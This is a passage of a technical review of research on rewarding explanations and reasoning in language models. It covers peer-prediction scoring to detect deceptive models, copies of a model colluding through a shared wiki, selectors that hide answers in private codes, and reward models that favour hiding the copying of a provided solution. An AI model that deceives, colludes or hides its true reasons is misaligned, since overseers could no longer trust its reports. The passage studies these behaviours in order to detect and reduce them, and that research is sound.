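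[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ].

The required numbers can be large. Suppose a question has four options, and nobody ever gives any option a probability below 1%. Each constant is then at most log 97, or about 4.6. The formula requires about 7,500 participants and 7,500 experts to ensure with 95% confidence that nobody can gain more than 0.1 nats by being dishonest. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires more than seven million of each, even if the constants stay the same. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so many fewer may be enough in practice. But the theorem can't explain why the method would work with the one expert and handful of participants used in most of the experiments.

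The main experiments also don't reward the experts. Each uses an existing model as the expert, without training it to forecast the participants' answers, and assumes that it is honest. Qiu and colleagues argue that weak models are unlikely to be deceptive, but even an honest expert can be badly wrong about what one answer implies about another, and a participant can then gain from its errors.

### Repairing a deceptive model

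For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. First they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate.

To repair the damaged model, they used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters. They paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the high-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on pairs chosen by a language model acting as judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

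This shows that a very weak expert can pick out useful training answers. But three of the four participants were undamaged copies of the damaged model being trained, so most of the preferred answers probably came from them, and the damaged model may have learned mainly to imitate them. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, which suggests that the training restored lost accuracy but did not raise it beyond the original level.

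*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used a related method to improve ordinary models. The method has different models answer in turn, combines their answers, and uses how well the answers predict one another to decide how strongly each model should learn from the combined answer. This raised accuracy on several mathematical benchmarks without using known correct answers or an outside judge.

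### Weak experts and strong liars

Qiu and colleagues then tested how well the scores separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Honest and deceptive participants were copies of the same model with different prompts, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. The scores detected deception better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and they still worked when the participants were more than 100 times its size. Judges got worse, and their scores were less accurate than random guesses when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge.

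Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A witness makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone, but a weak juror depends on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and dishonest testimony does a lot of harm.

They also checked whether answers scored well merely because they resembled those of an honest majority. The trend held when the participants came from three different model families, when half of them were deceptive, and when the deceptive model had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. The trend was less regular in another test, which measured how often an honest model outscored a deceptive copy of itself. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as participant, the honest copy scored higher 80% of the time with the 0.5-billion version as expert, 44% with the 3-billion version and 74% with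 the 7-billion version.

Detecting deception is also different from recognising correct answers. The table shows how the scores of individual answers correlated with whether they were correct.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
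| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that correlations with a yes-or-no variable tend to be low. This could account for the small correlations, but not the negative ones. One possible reason for those is that a strong expert needs no help with easy questions, so even correct answers to them score low. Training on pairs of answers to the same question would avoid that problem.

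Averaging over whole domains gives higher correlations. The average score correlated with accuracy at 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but at only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters, also tended to score higher than smaller ones.

### When several models are wrong together

The method is most vulnerable when participants are wrong in the same way. Suppose the question about the US state closest to Africa (Maine, though most people say Florida) has four options, and a weak expert has no idea which is right. It starts with 0.25 on each, then gives 0.7 to whatever the source says and 0.1 to each of the others. The source knows that the answer is Maine, but expects the target to say "Florida" with probability 0.8 and "Maine" with probability 0.2. Its expected rewards are

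"Florida": 0.8 log(0.7/0.25) + 0.2 log(0.1/0.25) = +0.64
"Maine": 0.2 log(0.7/0.25) + 0.8 log(0.1/0.25) = −0.53.

The payment rewards agreement because the expert doesn't know about the misconception. Under the first theorem's assumptions, the expert would know about it and would still give "Florida" a probability of 0.8 after reading "Maine", so the source would have no reason to lie. The three earlier questions in the expert's prompt are meant to teach it how the participants' answers are related, but a small model may not learn much from so few examples.

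Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

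On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Rewarding agreement therefore penalises a model that is right when most of the others share a mistake.

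Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten language model judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth only about 3.5 independent judges. The earlier discount for experts who share evidence gives the same figure: 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5. The most accurate judges had even more closely correlated errors.

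The theorems don't cover deliberate deception by several participants. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better than them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored better when two of the four were deceptive. With three deceivers, the results differed between domains, although a participant still did better on average by answering honestly than by joining them.

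These deceivers had the same instructions, but they didn't agree on what to say. If models coordinated their false answers, those answers could be much easier to predict from one another. The models might not need to communicate to coordinate. In *More than Independent* (2026), copies of a language model had to answer a quiz without sharing answers, but could write to a common wiki. Although nobody told them that the other players were copies, they passed answers to each other by guessing the same page titles. The average rate of this collusion rose from 17% in pairs to 56% in groups of 128.

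Groups that mixed models colluded less than single-model groups did on average, because each model formed its own community. Choosing participants from different model families should therefore make coordinated lying harder, but it would do less to prevent shared mistakes, which Kim and colleagues found across models from different companies and with different designs.

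## Rewarding reasoning by the probability of the known answer

Qiu and colleagues scored answers against other models' answers because nobody could check them. Often a trainer already has the correct answer and wants a model to produce good reasoning that leads to it. The trainer can then reward an explanation by the probability a receiver assigns to the known answer after reading it, which removes the reward for agreeing on a shared mistake. But in most of these systems the receiver also learns during training, so the explainer and receiver can develop a private code.

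### Two networks that learn together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one network to pick words from a beer review and another to predict the reviewer's rating from those words alone. The network that picks the words, the selector, is the explainer, and the other is the receiver. Neither saw any examples of good explanations. Training minimised

(predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ₁ × (words picked) + λ₂ × (switches between picked and unpicked words),

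which favours short, unbroken phrases. When the target was the rating for the beer's appearance, the selector picked 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences about appearance. For a rival method based on attention weights, the figure was 81%.

Training the receiver alongside the selector corrects overreactions to a phrase, like the car buyer's to the timing belt, because they make the receiver less accurate. As its reading error shrinks, the average gain approaches the mutual information between the picked words and the target. But a code can have the same mutual information with the target as plain speech.

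Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a medical example in which a patient has either pneumonia or a cold, with equal probability. The selector has access to the full medical record but can show the receiver only one item. It shows the patient's height if the record points to pneumonia and the patient's hair colour if it points to a cold, though neither is related to the diagnosis. If the record always determines the diagnosis, a receiver trained with this selector learns that being shown any height means pneumonia. The probability it assigns to the correct diagnosis rises from 0.5 to 1, a gain of ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the largest possible gain for any explanation. A receiver that used only the actual relationship between height and pneumonia would stay at 0.5 and gain nothing.

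Everything the selector shows is true. It passes on the diagnosis through its choice of what to show, which is called encoding.

### Evidence of encoding

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that joint training favours such codes. If the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best strategy under a length penalty is to show at most one feature. They also found that a method called L2X learned to explain images of handwritten digits by showing a single pixel, from which its receiver identified the digit 96.0% of the time.

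*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes the same problem in text, where a selector could show the first word of a review for one class and the last word for the other. In one of its experiments, the selector received a predicted label before it picked words. For a review that described a beer as cloudy and "like swamp water", it picked a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no".

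The remedy in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* is an adversary that tries to predict the label from the words left over. The selector pays a penalty of

max(L_picked − L_left + h, 0),

where L_picked is the receiver's loss, L_left is the adversary's loss and h is the required difference between them. This works against the code in the medical example, because the symptoms are still in the unpicked part of the record and the adversary can diagnose the patient from them.

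Jethani and colleagues instead train the receiver separately, on features chosen by coin flips. It learns what each combination of features says about the class, and has no chance to learn the selector's code. The selector then maximises

log q(y | features shown) − λ × (number of features shown),

where q is this receiver's forecast. When they used such a receiver to test L2X's single pixels, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about what guessing would achieve with ten digits. Selections from their own method, REAL-X, scored 86.7% on the same test. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, with 1 the best.

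### What a separately trained receiver misses

Codes can also hide why a feature matters. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a heart scan best predicts whether a patient with chest pain will survive if the patient's level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray is the better predictor. Suppose, using the probabilities from Puli and colleagues' main mathematical example, that each of the three tests is equally likely to be good or bad news and that the relevant image predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time.

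| What the selector shows | Gain with a jointly trained receiver (nats) | Gain with a receiver trained on random selections (nats) | Extra information in the choice (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always troponin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the heart scan | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Whichever image is relevant | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All three results | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |

A selector that shows only the relevant image leaves out troponin, although troponin determined its choice. With a jointly trained receiver, this doesn't lower its reward. The adversary doesn't discourage this omission either, because troponin and the irrelevant image together don't help predict survival. A separately trained receiver doesn't infer anything from the choice of image, so it forecasts 0.7 instead of 0.9, and showing all three results earns a higher reward. But if the selector can show only one result, choosing the relevant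 image still earns three times as much as always showing the heart scan.

Puli and colleagues therefore define encoding directly. An explanation encodes if the selector's decision to show certain features provides information about the target beyond what their values provide. They measure this as the mutual information between that decision and the target, given the values shown (the last column of the table). It is 0.69 nats in the example with height and hair colour. They use this measure to build a score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every explanation without encoding above every explanation with it. Using STRIPE-X, they found encoding in explanations that language models produced for the sentiment of film reviews.

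Always showing troponin gives the receiver no information about survival, but because it involves no encoding, that guarantee requires it to rank above showing the relevant image. The score also depends on estimates of how the features and the target are related.

### Explanations that state the answer

An explainer that writes its own text has the simpler option of stating the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage and count an explanation as leaking if a receiver can guess the answer from it without seeing the question. By this test, about 85% of human explanations leaked in a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% in a set about whether one sentence implies another. Good explanations often leak, so Hase and colleagues don't regard it as a fault, but they want to measure what else an explanation contributes.

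Their measure, LAS, takes the receiver's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without. It averages this difference separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then gives the two averages equal weight:

LAS = ½ (average gain when leaking + average gain when not leaking).

In the experiments, the target is the answer a model gave, which may be wrong, but the same formula works for known correct answers.

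Equal weighting makes the score depend heavily on a few cases. If 970 of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 determine half the score. Three more successes among those 30 would raise it by 5 percentage points, more than the entire 4.3 that human explanations scored on the sentence task. The leakage test would also probably miss an explanation that says only "the second choice", which doesn't reveal the answer to someone who can't see the choices but does reveal it to anyone who has the question.

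Hase and colleagues also used a version of the measure as a training reward, with p for the receiver's probability of the answer:

α p(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) p(answer | explanation).

Only one of the four models trained this way with the more stable method had a significantly better LAS score. In one case leakage fell from 86% to 75%.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, subtract the value of an empty explanation. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty explanation is a sentence saying that they keep fresh in the refrigerator. If b is this sentence and r is the real explanation, the score is

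log g(answer | r, b) − log g′(answer | b),

where g and g′ are separately trained receivers. This is predictive gain measured in the usable information of limited readers. Repeating b earns about zero, whereas LAS scored such repetitions highly. But the score can be positive for an explanation of a wrong answer. *RORA* (2024) points out another flaw, which is that the receivers see b but not the original question. Simply restating the question therefore earned a high score of 0.436.

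*RORA* gives the receiver the question from the start and measures what the explanation adds,

log f(answer | question, r) − log f(answer | question),

with a receiver f designed to be robust to leaked answers. It doesn't check whether the explanation is factually correct.

Researchers developed these measures mainly to evaluate small models that chose among a few labels. Since 2025, they have mainly used the idea behind the measures to train language models to reason, usually without these controls. The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* treats rewards based on the probability of a reference answer as a family of training methods.

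### Reasoning as the explanation

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Training usually gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This works for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but elsewhere a correct answer may be worded in many ways.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the check with a method called VeriFree. The model reads a question x and writes its reasoning z. The trainer then cuts off the model's own answer, puts the reference answer a in its place, and computes the probability that the model itself gives to a at that point. The reward is

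π(a | x, z),

where π stands for the model's probabilities. The reasoning is the explanation, and the model is both explainer and receiver.

If only one wording of the answer is correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward from checking. For example, if the reasoning gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, a checker would give a reward of 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that this makes the training signal less noisy. But if several wordings are correct, the reward is too low. A model that splits its probability evenly between "8/5" and "1.6" is always right but gets a reward of only 0.5.

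The probability of a long answer is tiny. If the model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the reward is practically zero whatever the reasoning says. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers shorter than seven tokens. Other methods use different formulas:

- *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them.
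- The log-probability reward is log π(a | x, z), the log score of the model's forecast. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses it because a reward of 0 or 1 says little about how good the reasoning was.
- JEPO rewards a group of G chains of thought for the same question by the logarithm of their average probability, log [(1/G) Σ π(a | x, zᵢ)].
- NOVER ranks the chains of thought for each question by how well a copy of the model predicts the answer from them. It gives shorter reasoning a bonus only if that reasoning also improves the prediction.

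### A lower bound on the log likelihood

The model could write many different chains of thought for one question, so its overall probability of giving the right answer is the average of π(a | x, z) over all of them. Since the logarithm is a concave function,

log E[π(a | x, z)] ≥ E[log π(a | x, z)],

where E is the average over chains of thought. The left side is the log likelihood of the answer, and the right side is the average log-probability reward. Training on that reward therefore raises a lower bound on the log likelihood.

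The average reward can be far below the logarithm of the overall probability. Suppose half of a model's chains of thought give the answer a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The overall probability is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.69, but the average reward is −1.20. If every chain gave 0.4, the average reward would be higher, at −0.92, even though the model would be right less often. JEPO's group reward narrows the gap between the average reward and the logarithm of the overall probability.

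VeriFree's reward is the linear score, which favours exaggeration, so training on it should produce overconfident models. Training on the log score should produce better calibrated ones.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. The table shows their results for Llama on mathematics problems with short answers. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference answer. A perplexity of 2 means that the model assigns each token of the answer a probability of one half on average (using the geometric mean).

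| Training | Correct when giving the likeliest answer | Correct when sampling an answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 11% | 67.3 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer | 43% | 41% | 13.9 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44% | 41% | 7.1 |
| Average token probability (as in *RLPR*) | 44% | 38% | 3.0 |
| Log probability | 43% | 35% | 2.2 |
| Imitating reference answers, with no reasoning | 14% | 10% | 2.6 |

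All four rewards produced about the same accuracy when the model gave its most likely answer, but only the log score also produced good forecasts. Its lower accuracy with sampled answers is expected of a calibrated model. If a model correctly gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, it is right 70% of the time when it chooses the more likely answer and 58% when it samples from its forecast.

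This also helps to settle a disagreement. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier results in which methods based on log probabilities did worse than checking answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues believe those methods did worse because the earlier experiments sampled answers. They also found no strong difference between JEPO and the simpler log-probability reward when models gave their most likely answer.

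Zhou and colleagues tested VeriFree by training Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many fields. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a second model as checker. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, its score rose from 31.0% to 38.0%, compared with 37.1% with the checker. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did about equally well under both methods.

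### What happened to the reasoning

VeriFree lengthened the models' average responses on MMLU-Pro by 27% to 50%. A model trained without any mathematics questions also improved on mathematics tests. The reasoning, or the model's use of it, must have improved more generally, because a code that merely linked certain phrases to certain answers wouldn't transfer like this.

With the log-probability reward, Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw the reasoning on short mathematics answers shrink early in training and then grow back. On long answers it shrank and never recovered. On mathematical proofs, Llama's reasoning fell from 474 tokens to 9, of which about 5 were formatting. The model's perplexity was 3.04, the same as for a model trained to write the proof without reasoning. The average token probability used in *RLPR* led to the same collapse. With VeriFree's reward, the reasoning kept its length,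 but only because the probabilities were too small for the model to learn anything.

Comparing these models with ones that didn't reason gives a rough measure of predictive gain. For short answers, perplexity fell from 2.63 without reasoning to 2.21 with it, a gain of log(2.63/2.21), or 0.17 nats per token. For proofs, the gain was zero. In the untrained models, the reference answer had a lower log probability after longer reasoning, which explains why training shortened the reasoning at first. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried penalising short reasoning and keeping the model closer to its original behaviour. Both kept the reasoning long but worsened the predictions.

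They don't have a full explanation. One possibility is that a model has room to work things out internally while it writes a long answer, so it gains little from reasoning aloud first. Another is that useful long reasoning takes more training to learn. The original JEPO experiments ran about ten times longer, and their models eventually did better on long answers than models trained without reasoning.

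### When the explainer is its own reader

The mechanic knew things that the buyer didn't, but a reasoning model has the same question in front of it before and after it writes. Its reasoning depends only on the question and chance, so it would add no information about the answer for a reader with unlimited computing power. It can still help the model by processing the question into what Xu and colleagues call usable information. Under this reward, reasoning is complete if it is complete for a reader with exactly the model's abilities. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to include steps it can do without writing them down, even if a human reader would need them.

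Sharing one set of parameters also makes the training joint. With the log-probability reward, each update follows the average of

log π(a | x, z) ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a | x, z),

where ∇ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The term with ∇log π(z | x) trains the explainer, by making reasoning more or less likely according to its reward. The other term trains the receiver to predict the reference answer after whatever the reasoning happened to say.

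Zhou and colleagues illustrate the danger with reasoning that concludes there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The update still trains the model at full strength to answer "6" after that reasoning. VeriFree multiplies both terms by π(a | x, z) instead, so if the model gives "6" a probability of 0.01 after that reasoning, this training is a hundred times weaker. But this protects only against mismatches to which the model still gives a low probability. If the model has already learned to answer "6" after reasoning that ends in 7, VeriFree gives such reasoning nearly the full reward and reinforces the mismatch.

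Such a habit is harmless to a user who wants only correct answers, but it matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to find out why the model gave its answer. None of the rewards above directly encourages reasoning that explains this, and reasoning that states the right answer after a series of false steps can score as high as a sound derivation.

A separate receiver can test for the problem, as it did for L2X's pixels. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) has a different model predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. If the reasoning helps only the model that wrote it, it may contain a private code, or the other model may be too weak to follow it. NOVER uses a separate copy of the model during training, but keeps synchronising it with the model being trained, so the copy can learn any code the model develops. A fixed receiver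 couldn't learn the code, but the model could learn which phrases make that receiver assign too much probability to the answer.

Some newer methods reward the steps as well as the answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes one called P2S, which has a model write several candidate chains of thought while it can see the correct answer. P2S filters these and keeps the one that makes the answer most probable as the reference chain. It then rewards each part of a new chain of thought by how much that part improves the prediction of a later part of the reference chain. A false step in the middle can therefore lower the reward, provided the reference chain doesn't contain the same false step.

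## Training models to describe their own behaviour

A model can also explain its own behaviour, in which case the target to predict is what it does on related inputs. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model may want to know whether it would refuse a similar request, or change a diagnosis if the patient were ten years older. Running the model on the new input shows whether the prediction was right, without a long wait or a second reviewer.

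Researchers call a model simulatable to the extent that someone can predict its outputs, and they judge an explanation by how much it improves those predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the receiver of the explanation predicts the output for the input it explains. In counterfactual simulation, the receiver sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the output for an altered input. Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted measure used forward simulation, where an explanation can state the answer. Giving away the answer is harder in counterfactual simulation, because the model usually writes its explanation without seeing the altered input.

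### How much self-explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure predictive gain with accuracy instead of the log score. Their normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a receiver predicts 80% of a model's answers correctly without explanations and 86% with them, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, meaning the explanations cut the receiver's errors by 30%. A negative NSG means the explanations made the receiver's predictions less accurate overall.

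Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models, then among the strongest available. The models answered two-choice questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave, and explained their answers. Each altered input was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five models acted as receivers for 7,000 pairs of original and altered inputs. Explanations from all 18 models raised the receivers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11% to 37%. Across datasets, the average NSG ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

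Any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease indicates to the receiver which features are likely to matter, so these gains don't show that the models have special self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
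|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations improved predictions more than outsiders' explanations did in every model family, so they probably contain some information that an outsider couldn't get from the answer alone. But the outsiders' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the same gain. Rewarding NSG would therefore mostly mean rewarding a good account of the task.

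Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a similar advantage after training. They fine-tuned several models to describe what happens inside one of them, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. That model generally learned to explain itself better than the others learned to explain it, even when they were more capable. This training needs correct explanations to copy, whereas rewarding explanations for improving predictions needs only the model's behaviour.

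In Mayne and colleagues' study, all five receivers guessed wrong after 5% to 15% of the explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

People seem to gain less from self-explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions. The explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of 5%. With two language model judges, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and some abandoned correct guesses because of a persuasive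 detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. A reward based on a model's guesses could therefore favour explanations that make people more confident without making them much more accurate.

A model acting as receiver may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. The classifiers had got half of the test cases wrong, so a receiver that always gave the correct class would have scored 50%. Yet receivers given only the task and the class names scored over 70% on several datasets, because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

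Poché and colleagues then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the receivers had to rely on what they were given. The explanations that scored best revealed which label stood for which class, for example that "Class_0" meant surgeon, but nothing about how the classifier decides.

### Rewards for explanations that look right

Developers usually train language models to explain themselves with a different reward, a score from a reward model trained to imitate people's preferences. The score covers the whole response, including any explanation in it. The reward model's only input is text, so the score can reflect whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it matches how the language model reached its answer.

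Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told the model not to use the solution. The reward model they examined gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the book and lower scores to correct answers that mentioned using it. A model can therefore get the highest reward by copying the solution and hiding that it did so.

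An explanation counted as unfaithful if the model solved the problem only when the prompt contained the solution, and the model didn't mention using it. Training on the preferences of one reward model raised the rate of unfaithful explanations from 27.6% to 39.0%, judged by the majority of 16 responses to each problem. In a second task, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun in a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, without relying on stereotypes. The corresponding rate for this task rose from 12.7% to 26.0%.

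To reduce the problem, Ferreira and colleagues ran the model again without the solution or the profession. If the cue had produced the correct or stereotypical answer, they added a sentence saying so to the response before the reward model scored it. Training on these scores gave lower rates of 34.3% and 15.2%. When the model gave its single most likely response to each maths problem, however, the rate stayed close to 25% under both the ordinary and the corrected rewards.

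*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to rewarding an explanation for making the known answer more likely. Such a reward favours reasons that support the answer, even if they aren't why the model chose it.

### Rewarding admissions

Cheah and colleagues instead reward a model for mentioning a factor if and only if the factor changed its decision. Suppose that in a question, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers insert the word "secretly", and the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Its new explanation earns 1 if it mentions "secretly" and 0 if it doesn't. If the word hadn't changed the answer, the rewards would be reversed.

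Before training, there was almost no correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Training raised the correlation to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a set of questions the model hadn't trained on. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to say yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. The models learned to do this about equally well, but still tended to leave the word out when they explained their answers.

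In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The model produces its reasoning and an answer, and a second model, the receiver, reads both and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Hase and Potts compare this prediction with one made from the answer alone to see whether the reasoning helped or misled the receiver, and use the comparison to weight the training examples.

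When the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it to say that the cue influenced the answer. It tries up to ten times, stopping once the receiver predicts correctly. The model then learns to prefer the faithful version. Training with rewrites was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone, which also made the reasoning longer.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her. It mentioned her opinion in its reasoning but didn't disclose that this had influenced its answer. After training, it still agreed, but first wrote that it would normally say it was wrong and would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". The training rewards the model for disclosing that it defers to users, whether or not it stops deferring.

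Cues changed a minority of answers, so a receiver could be right fairly often by always guessing that a cue had no effect. Hase and Potts therefore report the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the receiver detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A receiver that always guesses "no effect" scores zero on this measure. Training raised the measure by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. On one of them, the receiver detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

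Accuracy improved by only about 2 percentage points when the altered inputs were ordinary related questions, such as the same question about a different mixture. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from changes in the model's answers, since predictions made without the reasoning improved too. Training also did little for cues that argue against an answer, where the measure rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that argue for one.

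A correct prediction doesn't confirm the stated reason, because the model would earn the same reward for inventing a different influence that led the receiver to the same answer.

### Coins that come with a forecast

In *Self-CTRL*, published in June 2026, Pres, Ruis and colleagues reward consistency between what a model states about itself and what it does. In their simpler experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 100 biased coins, each with a name and its own probability of heads. Given a name, the model writes a string of 100 flips. Separately, it writes a short program that states the coin's probability of heads, which serves as the explanation.

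If the string contains h heads and t tails, a program that states the probability p earns

[h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t).

The reward is the average log score of p, the stated probability of heads, as a forecast of the model's flips. Suppose the model writes heads 70% of the time for a coin. Stating 0.7 scores an average of −0.61 nats per flip, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The log score is strictly proper, so the model does best by stating the rate at which it writes heads. A formula calculates the score, so no reader can misinterpret the explanation.

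The initial training gave the model the true probabilities of 50 coins, but only examples of flips for the other 50. Pres and colleagues then used the reward on 40 of those and kept the last ten for testing. They used R² to measure how well the stated probabilities matched the actual flips, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the model does no better than stating the average for every coin. On the test coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

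### What accuracy doesn't pay for

Most of the other measures in this section count correct guesses. Accuracy is a proper score, because a receiver does best by guessing the outcome it assigns the higher probability. But it isn't strictly proper, since every forecast above 0.5 leads to the same guess.

Suppose a model refuses 70% of requests of a certain kind, with no pattern that anyone could describe. The table compares three statements the model might make, assuming the receiver believes each one.

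| The model's statement | Receiver's probability of refusal | Accuracy if the receiver guesses the likelier outcome | Accuracy if the receiver samples its guess | Expected log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I always refuse" | 0.99 | 70% | 70% | −1.39 |
| "I usually refuse, about 70% of the time" | 0.70 | 70% | 58% | −0.61 |
| "I refuse slightly more often than not" | 0.55 | 70% | 52% | −0.66 |

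If an explanation is rewarded by the accuracy of the receiver's guesses, saying "always" gets the same reward as telling the truth when the receiver guesses the likelier outcome. Saying "always" gets a higher reward when the receiver is a language model that samples its guess from its forecast, because accuracy then becomes the linear score, which favours exaggeration. Of these scores, only the log score gives the true statement the highest reward.

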